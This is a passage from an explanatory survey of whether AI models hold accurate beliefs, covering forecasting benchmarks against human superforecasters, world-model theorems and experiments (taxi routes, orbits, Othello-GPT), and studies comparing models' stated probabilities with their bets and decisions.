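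Metaculus, a forecasting platform, makes a more direct comparison. Its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It then combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, does the same for the ten best bots, and compares the two. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

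| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The spring result has a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' summer lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

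On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. In the spring Cup, humans came first and second and an AI came third.

The win is weaker evidence than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that a Cup has about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part in every forecasting competition. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 will do worse than one who says 0.5 in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen. More questions reduce the role of luck, but slowly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster who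 makes random errors still beats a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question competitions.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares the Cup results to exhibition matches. But the Cup results, together with the ForecastBench and Metaculus comparisons, make it hard to deny that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions of this kind.

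### Predicting the results of experiments

Social-science experiments provide another kind of unseen case. Researchers might show one group of people a message in favour of a policy, show another group nothing, and measure how much each group supports the policy. The difference in support is the treatment effect.

In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how representative Americans would respond under each condition, and used the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 over 476 effects in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting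 Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*.

GPT-4's training data might have described some of these experiments, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were not public before its training cutoff. The correlation remained high, so GPT-4 was probably not just recalling results. It may still have relied on similar earlier experiments, but we would expect a model with accurate beliefs about people to be able to apply them to new cases.

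Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the truth, although each is twice the true effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, so its predictions would be more useful for choosing the best of several messages than for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost. The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many treatments at once, but they were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

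Further training can improve simulations of this kind. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open-weight models on a large dataset built from social-science experiments. The models' simulated responses matched the distribution of human responses 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o's did.

Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warned when the *Nature* study appeared that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people. The study's method makes it particularly hard to say what GPT-4 believed, because GPT-4 was asked only what individual participants would answer, not how large an effect would be. It might have given a different estimate if asked directly, just as older models gave the right odds for a die but assigned skewed probabilities when completing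 a sentence about it.

### Copying the market

ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets models see a market price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would do by always submitting the price in the prompt. The table gives scores on the Brier Index (higher is better) for market questions in August 2026.

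| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The models that ForecastBench itself tested were barely better than always predicting 50% when they weren't shown the market price. Seeing the price made their forecasts much more accurate, but still less accurate than if they had used the price itself as their forecast.

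Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. This is a harsh standard, because that price was more accurate than the older one in the prompt. Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat the market before the correction, but one would expect about two forecasters in a field this large to do so by luck. One of the superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly said that, with enough evaluations, some AI system will beat the human score by chance.

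A model that copies its probability from a market price can still believe it. Someone who hears a 70% chance of rain on the radio and takes an umbrella believes the forecast, even if they know nothing about meteorology. The model's credence could likewise be accurate, and the model could act on it. But its score would be almost no evidence of how accurate its beliefs are on questions that have no market.

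The same applies to base rates, the frequencies with which similar events have happened before. A model could forecast that a swimming record will stand through the month because most records do, without knowing anything about the swimmer. FRI thinks dataset questions may favour AI because they involve looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about unusual events.

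### Which belief earned the score?

A forecast normally depends on several beliefs, and errors in them can cancel out. Suppose two models forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates.

| Probability that... | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| inflation falls | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| the bank cuts rates if inflation falls | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| the bank cuts rates if inflation does not fall | 0.2 | 0.4 |
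| the bank cuts rates | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model A's forecast is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and Model B's is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. The models will get the same score whatever the bank does, although they disagree about inflation and about how the bank would respond to it. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to score their inflation forecasts as well, or ask a conditional question, such as how likely a cut is if inflation falls.

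AI systems may be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that they did significantly worse when FRI tested this about a year earlier. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Questions about causes are even harder. Rain is more likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. A model can therefore be right about a conditional probability and wrong about what would happen if someone intervened.

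It can also be unclear whose beliefs a score measures. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it settles on a probability. The score is evidence about the whole system, and the final probability may not match what any single model in it believed.

### From one answer to the next

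People who decide where to use a model have to guess how it will do on questions they haven't asked it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that guess in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

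For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second answer did not change people's estimates. When people did revise their estimates, the changes were fairly predictable. But a model's abilities may not follow the pattern people expect. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user may correctly restrict the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics. If the user then asks the second model equal numbers of questions on the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the first model will make no mistakes on the arithmetic questions it is asked. The second model therefore performs worse in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

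Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes had minor consequences. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a short interaction left people overconfident about what the models could do. GPT-4 is now an old model. Participants also saw only one answer before revising each estimate, so people with long experience of a particular model may judge it better.

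## Must a model that generalises well have accurate beliefs?

A model that does well on unseen questions probably has accurate information about them. Some researchers go further and claim that any system that behaves well across a wide enough range of new situations must have an accurate world model. A world model is an internal or implied model of how a domain works that could be used to predict the outcomes of new situations. Two theorems support this claim, but researchers have also trained models that perform very well even though their behaviour implies a badly wrong picture of the world.

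Rodney Brooks had already argued the opposite in 1991. He claimed that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by continually sensing and responding to its surroundings, without any internal picture of them.

### Coping when the environment changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that must make good decisions after their environment changes. One example is a doctor who judges patients' risk from their symptoms and medical history. The doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects, so the usual links between symptoms and diseases no longer hold. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

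Suppose fever and infection usually occur together, and a drug lowers everyone's temperature. If infection causes fever, a normal temperature no longer shows that a patient is well. If fever caused infection, the drug would prevent infections too. The same medical records fit both possibilities, so an agent that copes with this change and others like it must be right about the causal direction as well as the correlation.

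Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's value given its direct causes, P(vᵢ | paᵢ). A change is an intervention that sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. If regret is at most δ after every such change, an observer who knew all the agent's decisions could work out an approximate network P′ with

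|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. A perfect agent's decisions would reveal the network exactly. The converse also holds, since a network with small errors is enough to find policies with small regret.

The proof works by finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing whether a machine is faulty, and 30% of machines normally are. Someone then breaks each machine with probability q. The chance of a fault becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which passes one half at q ≈ 0.29, so a perfect agent starts to guess "faulty" at that point. An observer who sees the guess change there can calculate that 30% of machines are normally faulty. Mixtures that involve several variables reveal the causal links between them.

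The theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, and it has rare exceptions in finely tuned environments. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities and that the decision does not affect the environment, as when a classifier labels an image. Richens and Everitt think this last assumption mainly simplifies the proof. The assumption that the agent copes with interventions on every variable is much more demanding. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal structure. When regret is higher, weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

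### Reading a probability from a choice of goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions change their environment. The agent faces new goals while the environment's rules stay fixed. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions and follows a deterministic policy. The world model to recover is the set of transition probabilities P, which give the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

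A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of subgoals is its depth, n. A goal may also offer alternatives, so that completing either of two sequences counts as success. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If δ is 0.2 and a perfect agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate any transition probability with an error of at most

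√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly like δ/√n + 1/n.

In one example of the procedure, a robot has a lever that releases a ball with probability 0.3. The robot has to pull the lever ten times, but first it chooses between two goals by pressing a button. The green button commits it to getting at most k balls, and the red button commits it to getting more than k. The observer offers this choice for different values of k.

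| k | Chance of at most k balls | Chance of more than k balls | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 3. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by subtracting 0.5 from the value of k at the switch and dividing by the number of tries, which gives 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 tries, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. The robot never states a probability. The observer only needs to see which button it presses first and doesn't have to watch it pull the lever.

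An imperfect agent's choices give a slightly less precise estimate. If δ is 0.2 and there are 100 tries, the robot may choose the worse goal at k = 29 or k = 30, because that goal is still more than 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. Its switch can therefore come at 29, 30 or 31, which gives estimates from 0.285 to 0.305. The general bound is looser. For 100 tries, which correspond to a depth of 201, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.05.

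Even a weak agent's beliefs can be tightly bounded if its goals are long enough. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one has δ = 0.9, and the bound for the lever is then 0.145 with 100 tries but 0.0145 with 10,000. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to the event's probability. If the true probability is 0.001, δ is 0.2 and there are 100 tries, the bound is about 0.0035. The agent could then act as if the event were impossible, or several times as likely as it is, and still meet the standard. A very capable agent can therefore have inaccurate beliefs about rare disasters.

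The switch reveals the probability that the agent acts on, whether or not that probability is correct. If the robot switched at k = 6, the estimate would be 0.55. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure recovers an agent's own world model, true or false, as long as the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. The estimate is guaranteed to be close to the truth only if the agent succeeds. A robot that switched at k = 6 would press red at k = 5 and succeed about 5% of the time, when green would have succeeded 95% of the time. Savage's theorem does not require the agent to succeed.

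Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for the most experienced agents with goals of depth 600. The researchers had built these agents with explicit world models for planning, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not that an agent built without one would develop one.

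### What an agent can do without a world model

An agent needs no such model if its next action must achieve each goal immediately. Suppose one button turns on a light with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. An agent that wants light should press the first, and it should press the same button if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind put no limits on any single transition probability. Choosing between different actions shows which is more likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The lever goals reveal more because they compare two results of the same action, repeated many times.

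Pursuing new goals also requires less knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Suppose a switch makes a light and a buzzer come on together. An agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the light triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the light. But if someone removed the bulb, the agent would need to know this to predict whether the switch would still sound the buzzer.

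Neither theorem shows that an agent contains anything like a map of its environment. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from an enormous table that listed a good action for every goal and every history of events, even though no entry in the table represents a probability. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An interpretationist can still call the recovered probabilities beliefs, because they predict what the agent does. They would not count as beliefs under Herrmann and Levinstein's standards until someone found a representation that the agent uses. A table covering so many goals would be impossibly large, so a real system that succeeded this widely would probably compute its choices from something more compact, though neither theorem proves this.

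The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, which real systems rarely can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

### A taxi model with the wrong map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how well a model can navigate without an accurate map. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next direction. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route between new pairs of start and destination 97% of the time. Nearly all of its top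 predictions for the next turn were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

Legal moves are weaker evidence of accurate beliefs about the board than they seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, choosing columns at random would produce a legal move in more than 99% of positions, without any information about where the discs are.

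The test has two parts. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different intersections or have different destinations, the model should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other, and these should match the real map. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its steps a probability above 0.01. The test uses continuations of several steps because two places may allow the same next turn and differ only further on.

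They also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. A route to the destination always remained, and the model had to find it. In the table, "noisy" routes are the shortest after random changes to street lengths, and random routes wander through the city.

| Training routes | Same state treated alike | Real differences found | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours | 75% detours |
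|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

A single detour was probably enough to make the shortest-route model fail on most routes that contained one. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes that long would contain at least one, and about a third of the model's routes failed.

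Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, adding false streets only when they could not explain a route otherwise. Even the map from the random-route model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers passing above other streets. To check that a few random errors weren't the cause, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

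The random-route model coped with detours at half of all steps, even though its map was badly wrong. It was larger than the shortest-route model and had about 40 times as much training data. But the noisy-route model, which was as large as the random-route model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, failed as easily as the shortest-route model did. So the variety of the training routes probably mattered more than model size.

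Later work suggests that some of the failures depended on the design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that a model with more layers performed substantially better on this benchmark, while wider layers made little difference. It also changed the test so that no route required planning further ahead than the training routes had. Without that change, a model with an accurate map might still produce an invalid route because it planned badly. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the taxi routes to test whether training models to predict several tokens ahead also helps.

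Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The other models scored between 8% and 53%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

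### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Detours test whether a model can still do a familiar task when something disturbs it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could use what it had learned for a different task. In the paper's example from the history of astronomy, Kepler could predict planets' positions because he knew that orbits are ellipses, but this did not explain the orbits or help him understand anything else. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems.

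The researchers trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated sequences, each describing a different solar system. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

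F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to pick this up, but its predictions were poor.

To find out what the model had learned instead, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predicted forces. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in every sample.

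These results don't show that the original model had false beliefs about gravity, because it may have had no beliefs about gravity at all. A model that fits ellipses can have very accurate beliefs about where planets go without having any belief about what moves them. In that case, the strange formulas might come from the fine-tuning, in which the model had to produce forces without suitable knowledge.

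*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together. Even after training, the best linear reading of the tokens accounted for only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and in that reading a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the model couldn't work out a force that depends on distance.

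Liu and colleagues instead gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They report that the model then fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history, but learned to represent forces when it was given only the most recent positions. The original failure was therefore avoidable, but accurate prediction did not lead the model to Newton's law until the researchers changed its design.

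### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with 25 million parameters, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99% of its moves were legal, and later work found that the model first updates an internal representation of the board and then uses that representation to predict moves.

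The evidence that the model uses this representation is quite strong. Linear probes can read the board from the model's activations, and when researchers changed the represented board, the predicted moves changed to match. Richens and Everitt note that this worked even for boards unlike those in the training games. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) also concludes that the board representation causally influences the model's decisions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy from seven language models trained on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

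But a model can represent the board and still rely on shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points to studies in which Othello-GPT used brittle heuristics, and concludes that a world model may explain only part of a system's behaviour. One heuristic might be that a certain square usually becomes legal after a certain pair of moves. Many such rules together could give the right answer in most games without a complete representation of the board.

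Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to two Othello models that had looked about equally good on earlier tests. The model trained on synthetic games did well on both parts of the test and kept making legal moves when forced off course. The model trained on championship games did badly on the test and failed immediately when forced off course. As with the taxi routes, the model trained on more varied and less purposeful sequences learned more of the structure.

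The orbit study by Vafa and colleagues also included Othello. They fine-tuned models on new tasks that depended only on the state of the board, and checked whether each model gave the same answers for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71.

Another model, fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board, often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board often matched those on the real one. In those cases, it had recovered enough of the board to work out the legal next moves. A test of legal moves would therefore miss many of its errors, but they would matter for a new question, such as which player has more discs.

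### How wide must the range of situations be?

The theorems and the experiments are compatible. If an agent succeeds across the full range of goals or changes that a theorem requires, it must have an accurate world model. The taxi models succeeded only in a narrow range, and when the range widened, two of the three soon failed.

A false belief reduces performance when it leads to a different action than a true belief would. In the lever example, whether this happens depends on the range of goals. With ten tries, any credence between about 0.26 and 0.35 makes the robot switch at k = 3, so a robot that believes the probability is 0.28 chooses as well as one that knows it is 0.30. With 100 tries, the credence has to be between about 0.296 and 0.306 to give the best choice for every k. A robot with a credence of 0.28 switches at 28 instead of 30, so at k = 28 it succeeds 38% of the time when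 it could have succeeded 62% of the time.

Even then, it chooses wrongly for only two of the 101 possible values of k. If the tester picked k at random, the average loss would be tiny. A false belief can therefore survive a very large test if few of the questions depend on it. The number of new situations matters less than whether they include any where the mistake would change the action. Millions more requests for undisturbed shortest routes might never have exposed the shortest-route model's false map, but a few detours did.

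Brooks's idea suggests that false beliefs also do less harm when an agent can sense and correct its mistakes. A taxi driver who takes a wrong turn can read the street signs, but the taxi models received no information about their position except the list of turns. Sensing mistakes doesn't help when the first step can't be reversed. The robot can see that it is standing at the lever, but it still has to know the probability of a ball before it chooses a button. False beliefs about the consequences of actions therefore do the most harm when the agent can't experiment first or undo a mistake.

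It is unclear how far the theorems apply to present language models. To use the 2025 bound, we would have to know that a model meets a minimum standard on every relevant goal up to some depth, and no ordinary test establishes that. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the errors were small even without such a guarantee, but the environment had only 20 states. For a larger system, good performance is much better evidence of an accurate belief if the test includes situations where the most plausible false beliefs would lead to failure.

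## Do a model's beliefs predict its decisions in new situations?

An observer could infer the robot's belief about the lever from the button it pressed. Language models also state probabilities, so researchers can compare these with the models' decisions. If a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 10%, and this figure guides its decisions, the figure should help us predict whether the model will recommend a test or accept a bet on the diagnosis.

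A researcher can usually find some credence that fits the decisions a model has already made, so the test of an inferred belief is whether it predicts other decisions. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a similar check for safety testing. A developer sees a model's results on one set of tests and predicts its results on another. If the predictions are poor, the developer probably can't tell how the model will behave once people use it.

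### Bets against the model's own forecasts

Early comparisons of what models say and what they do found large gaps. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave 12 models 1,225 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked for a general view, and the other for a choice in a particular situation. For example, a model had to say whether GDP counts final or intermediate goods, then how much to add to GDP when a carmaker buys $900 of parts and sells the finished car for $20,000. GPT-4-Turbo's answers matched in 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But most of the pairs were about opinions and values, and a model may have no settled view on those.

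In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models state with the bets they make. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 Metaculus questions that opened after all the models' training cutoffs. They first asked each model for a probability, then showed it the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

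A model that gives an event a probability p should bet on it if p is above the market price m, and against it if p is below m. How much it should bet depends on its goal. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, a model with p above m should bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of that money on "Yes". With p = 0.35 and m = 0.25, the fraction is about 13.3%.

No model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of their money, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been. Six of the seven models always chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, so the models didn't simply misunderstand betting. Each model also usually chose the same side under a different goal, so the bets weren't random.

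One possible explanation is that the models revised their estimates. They saw the market price only when they had to bet, and the prompt told them to form an estimate first. Moving an estimate part of the way towards the price would not change which side to bet on. For example, a model whose estimate goes from 0.6 to 0.5 when the price is 0.4 should still bet on "Yes". But a model that worked out a new estimate from scratch could easily end up on the other side of the price, especially if its first estimate was close to it.

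Pal and colleagues also found that models updated their beliefs badly. They gave each model part of a patient's medical record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. The model's second probability of diabetes typically differed from the result of applying Bayes' theorem to its own estimates by 24 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability was also less accurate than the first.

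More accurate models updated much more consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Accuracy was less strongly correlated with consistent betting, with correlations ranging from 0.11 to 0.64 across versions of the experiment. The correlation between calibration and consistent betting ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. Seven models are too few to establish correlations this weak, but the results give no reason to assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its stated probabilities.

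### Does the decision contain extra information?

The betting experiment assumes that a model accepts the goal in its prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* drops this assumption and examines whether any set of goals could lead a roughly rational agent with the model's stated probabilities to make the same decisions as the model.

"Roughly rational" allows for some randomness. The agent chooses a probability λₐ for each action a so as to maximise

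Σ λₐvₐ − C(λ),

where vₐ is the expected utility of the action given the agent's credence, and C is a penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. The utility of an action may depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on any other detail of the case. Without this restriction, the agent could simply want to do whatever the model did, and any behaviour would pass.

Two testable predictions follow. The first is that once we know the agent's credence, knowing its action should not help us predict the outcome any better. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these patients. But suppose it also diagnoses heart disease in 50 of them, and 20 of those 50 have it, compared with 10 of the other 50. Its diagnoses then contain information about who has the disease that its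 stated probability leaves out.

The second prediction is that as the credence rises, the agent's choices should shift steadily towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Let qₐ(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes action a, and let dₐ be how much more useful the action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. Then

Σ qₐ(p)dₐ

should never fall as p rises. The researchers don't know the values of dₐ, so they look for any values that would make the sum rise at every step. If none exist, no goals could explain the choices. This second test is necessary because a model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass the first.

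The researchers applied both tests to four medical tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used simulated children with fever or persistent crying, generated from probabilities that an expert in paediatric medicine had set. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, which they ran with both high and minimal reasoning. For each task, they sampled 200 patients and repeated the questions five times. They asked for the probability in one chat and for the decision in another, where the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

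All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. The researchers measured how serious the failures were by training one program to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the average squared error.

| Model | Reduction in error from adding the action | Tasks with a clear pass on the second test |
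|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

In the example with 100 patients, predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 0.4 for the patients the model diagnosed and 0.2 for the others gives 0.20, about 5% less. For a 15% reduction, about 24 of the 50 diagnosed patients and 6 of the other 50 would need to have heart disease. GPT-5's decisions therefore contained a little information that its stated probabilities left out, and Llama 4 Scout's contained much more. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix this.

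Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed the second test. In six others, the data were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way but sometimes didn't move at all. The remaining combination, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed outright. No model clearly passed on diabetes.

### One credence behind sixteen answers

These tests treat the stated probability as the belief, so a model can fail them by expressing its belief badly. Smolin and Wilder instead treat each answer as an imperfect measurement of one hidden credence, z. They ask a model many questions about the same case, estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

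The cases came from three domains. The first was screening patients for chronic kidney disease. In the second, the model read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social-science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. The researchers used 500 cases per domain and asked the model 16 questions about each case, always telling it to reason before answering. Three questions were about how likely the event was, and one of these required a number. The other 13 were about decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player.

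For decisions, their formula is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z),

where a = 1 means taking the action and logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)). Each question has its own α and β. Together they determine the credence at which the model is equally likely to act or not, while β, which must be positive, determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. The table shows the probability of acting when the switch is at a credence of one third.

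| Credence z | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 94% |

The stated number can also vary randomly, but its average must equal z, which puts the hidden credence on a probability scale.

The researchers estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. On other cases, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. The main score is the concordance index, the share of pairs that the predictions rank correctly. For decisions it equals AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

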